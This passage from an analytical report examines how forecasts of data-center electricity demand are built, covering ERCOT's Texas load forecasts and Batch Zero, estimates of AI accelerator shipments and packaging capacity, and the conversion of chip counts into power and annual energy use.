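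Two days after ERCOT filed its forecast, the commissioners declined to use it for planning. Their chair, Thomas Gleeson, asked for a way to turn it into "something that's more usable," according to KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*. The new rules allowed ERCOT to request a change based on "actual historical realization rates or other objective, credible, independent information," as quoted by Texas Scorecard.

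On May 18, in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT offered the commission two ways to adjust the forecast. One used a realization rate. ERCOT would calculate what share of the computing projects that utilities reported in 2025 with start dates before March 1, 2026 had started, and apply that rate to the other projects. Like the 2025 method, this draws on the projects closest to completion, so it could overstate how many of the others will start. It could also understate that number by counting a project that is six months late as a failure.

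The other way, which ERCOT preferred, was to use the results of Batch Zero, its first study of large customers as a group. Until then ERCOT had studied projects of 75 MW or more one at a time and had to repeat the work when others joined or dropped out. Batch Zero sorts them into three classes:

- Base load consists of the most advanced projects, which keep the full amount of power that earlier studies gave them.
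- Studied load consists of projects whose developers have shown control of a site, posted financial security and signed a notarized statement. ERCOT will work out how much power each can have.
- Excluded load has to wait for a later batch.

The commission chose Batch Zero on June 18 and told ERCOT to build the forecast on the base load, according to ERCOT (2026). It therefore rejected the realization rate for 2026. ERCOT planned to have the number in mid-August, after sorting the projects. On July 29, Vegas gave state senators a figure of roughly 175 GW for 2032, as Cobler (2026) reported in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*. That is less than half of the April forecast.

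On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a connection, and ERCOT stopped approving new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. It also postponed the final sorting of Batch Zero, and with it the adjusted forecast. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the provisional sorting ERCOT published in September classed 204 projects (66.4 GW) as base load and 158 projects (127.9 GW) as studied load, and excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW). Base load was about 13 percent of the total capacity, close to AEP's share, though the two tests are different and the match may be chance.

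Adding the 66.4 GW to the base forecast of 111 GW gives 178 GW for 2032, close to Vegas's figure. The total is a rough upper estimate, because some of the base load may already be running and the rest is at its requested size. At Rosenberg and colleagues' 40 to 50 percent, the 66.4 GW would add 27 to 33 GW to the peak.

By early December 2026, Texas still had no adopted figure. ERCOT had recommended waiting for the final sorting, and its report on which projects qualify was due on December 10. The National Law Review found no sign by late November that the pause on grid connections had ended, although the state had resumed issuing environmental permits. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium on data centers, which could reduce the Texas forecast again for reasons unrelated to demand.

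ERCOT's audit may yet produce the best evidence on duplicate requests. For the newer base load projects and for studied load, ERCOT (2026) lists documents that developers must or may have to provide, including deeds or leases, equipment purchase orders, and contracts with builders and with the company that will use the power. Some developers must also disclose substantially similar requests they have made elsewhere. ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail the audit or do not respond.

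### Enverus's lower estimate

Enverus starts its forecast from what developers are building, what power suppliers can deliver and how many chips are available, rather than from requests. It expects electricity demand in ERCOT to grow 3.9 percent a year through 2030, compared with 15.1 percent in the published outlook. Over five years, demand would rise 21 percent at the first rate and double at the second.

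The 15.1 percent almost certainly comes from the 2025 forecast, which ERCOT had already discounted. Rosenberg and colleagues' figures imply that ERCOT's customers used about 484 TWh in 2025. Adding the 498 TWh of growth in ERCOT's filing with FERC gives 982 TWh in 2030, a rise of 15.2 percent a year. At Enverus's rate, demand would grow by only about 100 TWh, a fifth as much. Demand that data centers meet from their own power plants explains part of the gap, but On Energy says Enverus's forecast is still well below ERCOT's after adding it back.

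Rosenberg and colleagues' forecast is closer to Enverus's. They expect Texas data centers to use 107 TWh in 2035, about 81 TWh more than in 2025. Their forecast is this low partly because they measured low use at older sites. They also expect Texas to have 42 GW of installed data center capacity in 2030. If those sites averaged half of their capacity, as Smith and colleagues estimate for data centers nationally, they would use 184 TWh a year, about 160 TWh more than in 2025. That increase is still less than a third of the 498 TWh.

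In June 2026, Enverus expected Batch Zero to admit 55 projects with 21.7 GW, according to Haubert (2026) in *ERCOT Large Load*. ERCOT provisionally admitted 362 projects with about 194 GW. Enverus had worked from a list of 197 projects and greatly underestimated how many developers would come up with the paperwork and the money. The 3.9 percent could still be right, because admission to a study does not mean that anyone will build the project.

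### The case against discounting further

Utilities have reasons to resist deeper cuts. Power lines take longer to build than data centers, and delay costs the developers too. BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Not all of that load is speculative. When the pause began, 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines due to connect by the end of 2026 had finished every step except getting ERCOT's approval to draw power. They expected to reach a combined peak of 6.6 GW within five years.

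Contracts are also getting stricter. In November 2026, the Texas commission's staff proposed a standard agreement under which a large customer would pay the full cost of its connection, make nonrefundable contributions toward transmission, and owe a minimum bill tied to its contracted peak. A developer would be less likely to sign three of these agreements for one campus. Such a contract protects the utility's revenue but does not guarantee the load, because a customer can pay the minimum bill for an empty building that uses no chips and almost no power. Even signed contracts therefore need some discount in a comparison with chip supply.

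The utilities' strongest argument is that much of the discounting has already happened. ERCOT took 62 GW off its 2030 figures before they entered the national sum, and PJM has its own discounting rules. Applying a realization rate for raw requests to the 90 GW of data center growth therefore discounts the same projects twice.

A second discount can still be right where the first was too small. Yes Energy's *ERCOT Winter 2026 Forecast Shows Lower Prices Compared to Previous Release* assumes that half of the contracted and letter-backed load in ERCOT's adjusted forecast will never appear, and forecasts a Texas peak of 117 GW in 2031. Rosenberg and colleagues' criticism of ERCOT's method gives some support for that discount. The same 50 percent would be harder to justify for PJM's load through 2028, which must already be backed by a service obligation or a construction commitment.

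## Estimating how many AI chips will be made

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so analysts have to estimate even past sales. They can divide a company's chip revenue by the average price of a chip, track shipments and orders through the companies that build and buy servers, or estimate how many chips factories can make. Revenue covers past quarters and, when a company gives guidance, about a year ahead. Orders extend six months to two years ahead, and factory plans perhaps two or three years. As of late 2026, none of these sources reaches 2030, so any figure for chip supply in that year is extrapolated from a trend.

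### Dividing revenue by price

Epoch AI, a research organization, uses revenue to estimate how many AI chips most large chipmakers sell. Nvidia, the largest, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch splits that revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each part by the chip's estimated price. For example, the H20, a weakened GPU that Nvidia made for China, brought in about $13 billion of Nvidia's $102 billion in AI computing revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025. At around $12,000 each, that comes to 1.1 million chips.

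Epoch AI's model can be checked against one set of totals from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October, not counting China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell GPU separately, so the second figure is equivalent to 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The errors are about 8 and 15 percent, which is close for an estimate that relies on press reports of prices.

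Custom chips are harder to count. Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys, and Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, reports its AI revenue for all customers together. That revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Epoch subtracted networking equipment, leaving $8 to $8.5 billion, and then about $1 billion spent by Meta, leaving $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch then estimated what each TPU model costs to make and added a profit margin of around 60 percent for Broadcom to get a price per chip. This gives about $12,000 for the TPU v7. Another research firm puts the price at $8,000, at which the same spending buys 50 percent more chips.

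Such estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, largely from the size of two data center campuses, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch adopted that figure. Most of the 90 percent ranges in Epoch's database, *AI Chip Sales*, run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. The Trainium2 estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number, a larger error than most of those ranges allow for.

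The database counts chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak computing speed with that of one H100. Companies sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the total to about 20 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that chips take one quarter to install after delivery, which leaves about 16 million in operation. Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65 percent of that quarter's total, and Google sold 976,000, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*.

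AI computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grows faster than the electricity the chips use because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 servers at 2.5 times the computing speed of an H100 but only 1.4 times the power, including its share of the other equipment. A forecast of electricity use therefore needs the number and type of chips, not just the H100-equivalent total.

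### The shipment counts behind the Berkeley Lab study

Smith and colleagues used chip counts from the International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. IDC's analysts collect production plans from server manufacturers, data on factory output and memory production, and the views of industry experts. They also forecast revenue and divide it by average prices, so their counts are not fully independent of the revenue method. They have less information about custom chips because the companies that design them rarely disclose how many they install.

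IDC counts just over 7 million accelerators in 2024, 73 percent of them GPUs and 27 percent custom chips, and forecasts 19 million in 2030. That works out to growth of about 18 percent a year, while London Economics assumed 10.7 percent. IDC expects the custom share to rise through 2026 and then return to its 2024 level, which implies roughly 14 million GPUs and 5 million custom chips in 2030. Omdia, another research firm, expects many more custom chips, though its count may include some that are not for AI. The Omdia estimates that Smith and colleagues obtained stop at 2026.

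Smith and colleagues use the IDC series as shipments to the United States. This overestimates US shipments of custom chips, because IDC uses its estimate of worldwide shipments as its US forecast. Google, for instance, rents out time on TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Smith and colleagues know of no data on how many custom chips go abroad. They also treat the GPU counts as US shipments, without a similar warning.

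Epoch AI's quarterly estimates cast doubt on that. IDC's share for GPUs implies a US count of about 5.1 million in 2024. Epoch's estimates add up to 3.8 million Nvidia data center GPUs worldwide that year, including nearly 1 million H20s for China. AMD's revenue of about $5 billion suggests perhaps another 0.4 million. The implied US count is therefore larger than the world total of about 4.2 million, and more than one and a half times the total without the H20s.

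IDC may include cheaper GPUs that Epoch's researchers leave out, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since H100s and H200s dominate IDC's 2024 mix. The totals for all accelerators are much closer: adding Google's 2.2 million TPUs and 0.5 to 1.3 million Amazon chips gives 6.9 to 7.7 million worldwide, excluding China's own chips. IDC's 7 million therefore looks more like a world total than a US one, and is best treated as an upper limit for the United States. In one scenario, Smith and colleagues cut shipments by 15 percent, partly to allow for chips installed abroad, but that cut may be too small.

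### Why chip forecasts fell while revenue forecasts rose

Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of IDC's forecast, from fall 2023 to December 2025. The number of accelerators forecast for 2030 fell by as much as half, yet IDC's revenue forecasts increased substantially between the middle and the end of 2025. Revenue forecasts can rise while chip forecasts fall if buyers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. For example, if a forecast changes from $600 billion of sales at $30,000 a chip to $720 billion at $60,000 a chip, revenue rises by 20 percent but the number of chips falls by 40 percent, from 20 million to 12 million.

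A change in what IDC counts explains another part of the cut. No one outside the chip companies has firm specifications for a GPU that will go on sale in 2029, so IDC forecasts high-end GPUs in units of Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell model. One B300-equivalent represents the same number and size of dies as a B300. If factories can supply 20 million large dies a year, that is 10 million B300-equivalents, whether Nvidia sells the dies as 10 million GPUs with two each or 5 million with four.

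IDC's analysts chose this unit because die supply limits the market, so they expect total die production to stay near their current estimates even if the products change. Power also rises with die area. If 10 million small GPUs contain the same total amount of silicon as 5 million large ones, the two groups should draw roughly the same power, but multiplying both counts by the same wattage would give estimates that differ by a factor of two.

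Existing chips also vary widely in how much power they use. Counting only the chips' rated power, 1 million of Google's TPU v5e would draw 225 MW and 1 million H100s 700 MW. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), executives said a planned 4.25 GW site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs, or 2.8 GW per million, which presumably includes servers and cooling. The packages that hold the dies are also getting bigger. Chipmakers measure them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a machine can print in one step, 858 square millimeters. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others, now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). An accelerator in 2030 could therefore contain two or three times as much silicon as one today.

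Revenue is an equally poor guide to power when prices change. Nvidia estimates its potential revenue per gigawatt of data center at about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, the generation it began shipping in August 2026. Sales of $100 billion would therefore equip 5.6 GW of Hopper, 4 GW of Blackwell or 2.5 GW of Vera Rubin. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75 percent in its next fiscal year. If it did, and customers switched entirely from Blackwell to Vera Rubin over that year, the gigawatts sold would grow by only 9 percent (1.75 × 25 ÷ 40 = 1.09).

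The real increase should be larger, because the switch will take longer and some customers will buy their processors and networking equipment elsewhere, which lowers Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt. But applying the 75 percent directly to electricity demand would almost certainly overestimate the increase.

### What the factories can make

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory and a package that joins them. A chip factory prints the dies on thin silicon discs called wafers. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Most large accelerators use TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) packaging, which places dies and memory stacks side by side on a connecting layer. The scarcest of the three limits how many accelerators can be made.

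TSMC's building plans give some view of wafer supply until 2028. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports that the company expects its capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its most advanced in production, to grow 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives production start dates for three new advanced-chip plants: one in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. Phone chips and ordinary processors also use this capacity, so its growth is not a forecast for accelerators.

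Packaging is closer to a direct count. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that manufacturers will ship 26 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centers worldwide in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, a Taiwanese news report from November 2026. TSMC will package 85.8 percent of them, or about 22 million. DIGITIMES puts demand for CoWoS at 2.165 million wafers that year, which works out to about ten accelerators per wafer. (The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because other kinds of processors use some of the wafers.)

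TSMC may not have enough capacity to meet that demand. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that put its CoWoS capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* (June 2026) reports an investment firm's estimate of 180,000 at the end of 2027. If capacity rose steadily between the two, TSMC could process about 1.9 million wafers during 2027, 14 percent less than DIGITIMES's demand figure. These estimates also imply growth of only 38 percent in 2027, while TSMC has spoken of its advanced packaging growing more than 80 percent a year through 2027. That figure is probably an average that includes faster growth in earlier years.

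Some of the overflow will go to other companies. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a TPU in 2028. The analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate Intel's capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Buyers can also pay to expand packaging capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports that Nvidia has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and is investing billions more at SPIL, another packaging company.

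DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million for 2027, which is more than the 19 million that IDC forecast for 2030. If the IDC series grew at a constant rate, it would reach about 11.5 million in 2027, less than half the DIGITIMES figure. The two forecasts cover different territories and may use different units, since IDC converts future high-end GPUs into B300-equivalents. But the IDC forecast is also 11 months older and predates the growth in chip sales during 2026, so it may well be too low.

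There is less evidence on memory, and most of it comes from a buyer. Nvidia's executives described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in August 2026 and expected supply to limit the company at least until January 2028. They gave no quantities, and a seller has some interest in calling its product scarce. But Nvidia has acted on this expectation. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the following quarter, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

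Larger chips also need more memory. TSMC's current 5.5-reticle packages hold up to 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the 14-reticle version planned for 2028 will hold 20. With a fixed supply of stacks, manufacturers could fill only 60 percent as many of the larger packages. Converting a memory forecast from stacks or gigabytes to accelerators would therefore also require an assumption about chip design.

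### How quickly the evidence runs out

Nvidia's supplier contracts show how far ahead the industry has made firm plans. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027.

| Period | Nvidia's commitments to suppliers | Other evidence on supply |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 to January 2027 | $69 billion | Nvidia's revenue guidance of about $130 billion for the quarter |
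| 2027 | $203 billion | Nvidia's 75 percent growth forecast; DIGITIMES's 26 million accelerators |
| 2028 | $92 billion | Amazon's plan to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by the middle of the year; estimates of packaging capacity |
| 2029 and later | $26 billion | TSMC's plans for larger packages; OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to about 12 GW of Nvidia equipment, which run through 2030 |

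About 70 percent of the $390 billion falls due by January 2028. Later amounts are smaller because Nvidia has not yet signed most of the contracts, and don't imply that it expects to make fewer chips. Tom's Hardware expects the company's purchases for fiscal 2030 to exceed its current commitments. The $390 billion total was $119 billion two quarters earlier, so the table could change a lot by the middle of 2027. OpenAI's 12 GW extends furthest, but it includes planned as well as existing commitments, and Nvidia is providing credit support for some of the sites.

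Even estimates for one year ahead have changed a lot. In August 2026, for the first time, Nvidia issued a forecast for the following fiscal year (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). It expected revenue to grow by 70 percent, while analysts had been expecting 44 percent. Nvidia said its customers' plans implied 100 percent growth, and that its forecast was lower because supply was limited. Three months later it raised its forecast to 75 percent because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

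In June, the investment firm estimated that TSMC's packaging capacity would be 220,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, while press reports in September put it at 260,000. From 180,000 at the end of 2027, that would be growth of 22 or 44 percent in 2028. If growth continued at those rates, capacity would reach about 330,000 or 540,000 wafers a month at the end of 2030, so the disagreement about 2028 alone would lead to a difference of more than 60 percent two years later.

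Package size widens the range further. At today's ten accelerators per wafer, those capacities would allow about 40 million or 65 million accelerators a year. If the average package doubled in area, only five would fit on each wafer, and the lower capacity would produce 20 million. Worldwide production in 2030 could therefore be anywhere from 20 million to 65 million accelerators, even if TSMC's capacity stayed within the range that analysts discuss. The range for total silicon is much narrower, which is another reason to forecast in units such as the B300-equivalent.

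TSMC's statements are not enough to determine which rate is right. The company is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026 and plans to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It has promised customers enough CoWoS capacity but has not said how much it will have in 2030.

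Load forecasts have the same weakness, since PJM requires firm commitments for only the next three years. Analysts can see firm chip orders slightly less far ahead. If shipments grow by 18 percent a year, as in the IDC series, and chips last five years, about half of the accelerators in service at the end of 2030 will have shipped in 2029 and 2030. Buyers have so far ordered very few of those.

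## Converting chips into electricity demand

To turn a chip forecast into an electricity forecast, an analyst has to add the power drawn by the equipment around each chip and then estimate how heavily the chips and equipment will be used. Different reasonable choices can more than double the result for the same chips.

### From one chip to a facility

Nvidia's current rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that each GPU is rated at 2.3 kilowatts (kW), up from an earlier 1.8 kW. Together the GPUs can draw 166 kW, which is 73 percent of Nvidia's 227 kW rating for the whole rack at its highest power setting. The other 61 kW goes to CPUs, internal switches, network cards and losses in power conversion.

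The racks also need network switches, storage, and servers that prepare data. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's previous-generation GB200 GPUs. Meta allowed another 11 percent of the racks' power for switches and 10 percent for storage and supporting servers. In the same proportions, a Vera Rubin rack needs another 48 kW. Multiplying the total by PUE adds cooling and electrical losses. Smith and colleagues expect PUE at AI facilities to fall slightly, to 1.136 in 2030, so the table uses 1.14.

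| Running total | Per rack (kW) | Per GPU (kW) | Multiple of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 166 | 2.30 | 1.0 |
| Complete rack | 227 | 3.15 | 1.4 |
| With networking, storage and supporting servers | 275 | 3.81 | 1.7 |
| With cooling and electrical losses | 313 | 4.35 | 1.9 |

Supermicro, a server manufacturer, gives almost the same figure. Its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a unit of 1,152 GPUs for each 5 MW, or 4.34 kW per GPU. The match is partly luck, since Meta's proportions come from smaller racks.

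The last step is the least certain, because PUE is only an annual average. For peak conditions, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless better evidence about a site is available. At those ratios the rack would need 330 or 385 kW.

Published ratings for the same product can also differ. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* lists 330 kW for a Vera Rubin cabinet, probably the maximum load its wiring and cooling must handle. Some racks can briefly exceed their rating. Lenovo rates its version of the GB300 NVL72, which uses Nvidia's B300 GPUs, at 135 kW but warns of peaks up to 155 kW.

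### Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by the quantity sold, then by 2.5, a single factor that covers servers, networking, cooling and everything else. For all the AI chips that the major manufacturers sold worldwide through 2025, this gives about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

The multiplier comes from a data center with GB200 NVL72 racks, but it is higher than the one at Meta's site, which uses the same GPU. Meta's site has 60 main switchboards of about 3 MW each, or roughly 180 MW including cooling. That is 2.2 kW for each of the 83,000 GPUs, 1.8 times the GB200's rated 1.2 kW. Part of the difference is because Meta limits its GPUs to less than their rated power. Meta calculated that only 74,000 would fit without the limit, which raises the multiplier to 2.0. For the older H100, rated at 0.7 kW, Meta's planning figures give 2.4.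 The multiplier seems to be falling as chips take a larger share of each rack's power.

Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW for the chips alone. Multiplying that by 1.9 to 2.4 would put the facilities at 23 to 29 GW, so Epoch AI's total is probably somewhat high even as a maximum. The total also includes chips that customers had bought but not yet installed, which Epoch AI estimates were about a fifth of the computing capacity sold.

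The 30 GW figure is an estimate of the capacity needed to run every chip at full power at the same time, so actual demand would be lower.

### What AI servers draw when measured

Engineers size wiring and cooling for a server's rated power, which is usually the sum of the maximum draw of its parts. The parts rarely reach their maximum together, and Nvidia describes rated power as "not a prediction of observed workload power." *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kW while training models, even with the GPUs almost fully busy. That is 82 percent of the manufacturer's 10.2 kW rating.

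Many published estimates of the energy used to train a model come from multiplying rated power by training time. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) tested this method against measurements and found errors of 27 to 37 percent. A statistical model fitted to measured data had an average error of 11.5 percent.

Meta's measurements cover far more machines. Each rack holds 36 GPUs, and the maximum draw of its parts adds up to 72.1 kW. Meta planned for 49.2 kW, partly because it limited each GPU to 960 watts instead of the rated 1,200. After installing the racks, Ardestani and colleagues ran a large training workload and corrected the racks' meters, which read too high. They found they could raise the GPU limit to 1,020 watts and stay within the planned 49.2 kW. The racks therefore drew about 68 percent of their theoretical maximum during training.

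Meta estimates that limiting a GB200 to 1,000 watts cuts its power use by 17 percent and its performance by only 5 percent. With a fixed power supply, Meta could install more GPUs and get about 9 percent more computing overall.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, usually draws less power than training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training peaked within about 3 percent of the available power, while inference left about 21 percent unused. Nvidia tested inference on Vera Rubin racks and reports that operators could reduce the power they reserve from 136 kW to 101 kW per rack without losing output. The higher figure is 60 percent of the rack's 227 kW rating. Nvidia sells the software that makes the reduction possible, so these results may come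 from favorable workloads.

All of these measurements are of running machines. There is much less evidence on how many hours a year the machines run, and electricity use depends at least as much on those hours.

### The Berkeley Lab model

Smith and colleagues published the most detailed public model of the whole chain from chips to electricity demand in June 2026. It starts from IDC's forecast of accelerator shipments through 2030 and assigns the chips to servers, because power ratings apply to complete machines. A 72-GPU rack counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each, and servers with custom chips hold five chips on average from 2026. This gives 1.5 million new AI servers with accelerators in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.

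Three equations do most of the remaining work:

Servers in service = last year's servers + this year's shipments − shipments from five years ago

Average power of a server = rated power × [u × a + (1 − u) × i]

Annual electricity = (servers × average power + storage + networking) × 8,760 hours × PUE

Here *u* is utilization, *a* is the share of rated power that a fully busy server draws, and *i* is the share that an idle one draws. Smith and colleagues apply the second equation to each type of server and the PUE to each type of data center, then add up the results.

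If servers last five years, almost 19 million AI servers would be in service in 2030, alongside 29.6 million conventional ones. The evidence on lifespan is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite reports of AI chips lasting only one to three years in some data centers, but also Google's statement that TPUs up to eight years old are still in full use.

For rated power, they use Nvidia's specifications and Omdia's estimates for other companies' chips. From 2026 they hold the rating of a four-GPU server almost constant, because IDC forecasts high-end GPUs as B300-equivalents. That rating could be too low, since a Vera Rubin rack has as many GPUs as a GB300 rack but is rated 68 percent higher. Unless the new GPUs also contain 68 percent more silicon, the power per B300-equivalent is rising.

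The idle share *i* is 20 percent, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that it could reach 50 percent in commercial data centers, where operators keep servers more active so they can respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the 20 percent figure but could not say what happens after customers take over the machines.

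Meta gives one reason why idle servers draw more power than expected. When thousands of GPUs pause together during training, their power use swings widely, which can disturb the grid. To prevent this, Meta's software runs meaningless calculations on the waiting GPUs, so that each GPU draws up to about 800 watts.

Smith and colleagues assume that utilization in 2030 is 80 percent for training and 20 percent for inference. Inference utilization is low because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, and many of them are little used at night. Berkeley Lab's previous report assumed 40 percent for inference, which Smith and colleagues lowered after talking to industry experts. They acknowledge that they have almost no measured data on this. They also assume that training's share of AI server power falls from 35 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2030, which makes average utilization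 in 2030 about 32 percent (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20).

Smith and colleagues do not publish a value for *a*, but Latif and colleagues' measurement suggests 0.82. At that value, the average AI server in 2030 draws 0.32 × 0.82 + 0.68 × 0.20 = 0.40 of its rated power.

The storage and networking projections extend the previous report's data to 2030. Networking stays near its 2024 share of 4.5 percent of all data center electricity. That may be low for AI sites, since Meta set aside 8 percent of its power budget for the network between GPU racks alone.

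PUE for all US data centers falls to 1.36 in 2030, compared with 1.136 for AI facilities, but the results imply a much higher ratio than 1.136 for AI servers. In the main estimate, AI servers use 55 percent of the electricity, or about 357 TWh, so cutting accelerators by 15 percent should save at most 54 TWh at the servers. The national total falls by 71 TWh, 1.3 times as much. This may be because many of the AI servers in the model are in older, less efficient buildings. If all AI servers ran at 1.136, the main estimate would be about 70 TWh lower.

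### Results for 2030

In the reference case, US data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. The other cases change one or more assumptions:

| Case | Change from the reference case | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 649 | |
| Fewer accelerators | 15 percent fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | −11% |
| Shorter life | Four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
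| More custom chips | 15 percent more custom chips | 664 | +2% |
| Harder-working inference | Idle power and inference utilization both 30 percent instead of 20 | 782 | +21% |
| Lowest combination | Fewer accelerators, shorter life, training utilization of 75 percent | 521 | −20% |
| Highest combination | More custom chips, life of 5.5 years, harder-working inference, training utilization of 85 percent | 843 | +30% |

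Smith and colleagues keep shipments the same, so the shorter chip life leaves fewer chips in service and lowers electricity use. They reason that buyers already take the expected life into account when they order. If buyers instead ordered replacements, electricity use would fall less or not at all.

Assumptions about use have the largest effect because the average server draws only 40 percent of its rated power, so the fleet could double its draw without any additional chips. Idle power matters most, since it applies to the 68 percent of capacity that is not in use. Raising it from 20 to 30 percent of rated power increases AI server electricity by about 17 percent, while raising inference utilization by ten points adds about 13 percent. If idle power were 50 percent of rated power, as some experts suggested, AI servers would use about 50 percent more electricity, and the national total would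 be near 890 TWh, above the highest combination.

The ranking also depends on how far Smith and colleagues moved each assumption. They changed chip counts by only 15 percent, and even the highest combination includes no additional GPUs. Doubling the number of AI servers would add roughly 475 TWh, far more than any case in the table does. DIGITIMES already forecasts more accelerators worldwide for 2027 than IDC did for 2030, so 843 TWh is not necessarily an upper limit on what chip supply would allow.

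*AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency used a similar method in 2025 and got 426 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to assumptions about shipments. The research institute EPRI starts from construction projects instead and gives a range of 383 to 793 TWh. Mytton also warns against forecasting AI energy from GPUs alone, because AI agents that carry out long tasks also need many ordinary processors.

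### Rated power, peak demand and average demand

Estimates of electricity demand for the same chips can vary widely, as shown here for a campus of 1,000 Vera Rubin racks. The table caps the servers' power at 82 percent of their rating, the measured maximum, and uses Berkeley Lab's assumptions for idle power and utilization. It keeps networking, storage and supporting servers at full power throughout.

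| Condition | Power (MW) | Electricity in a year at that level (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at rated power | 313 | 2.7 |
| Every server busy | 267 | 2.3 |
| Average over a year of training | 235 | 2.1 |
| Average over a year of inference | 138 | 1.2 |

A utility has to plan for the peak, which here is about 267 MW if all the servers are busy at once. The developer may ask for a connection of 313 MW or more, to cover every machine at its rated power. The average load determines how much fuel the power plants burn and how much electricity the utility sells. If the utility planned for the average of 138 MW, based on the campus's annual use of 1.2 TWh, it would be about 130 MW short in the busiest hour.

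*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) makes the same distinction in its cost estimates, giving each training server an average draw of 7.3 kW and a maximum of 8.5 kW. It sizes the power supply for the maximum. The average is 86 percent of the maximum, close to the 88 percent that the table implies for training.

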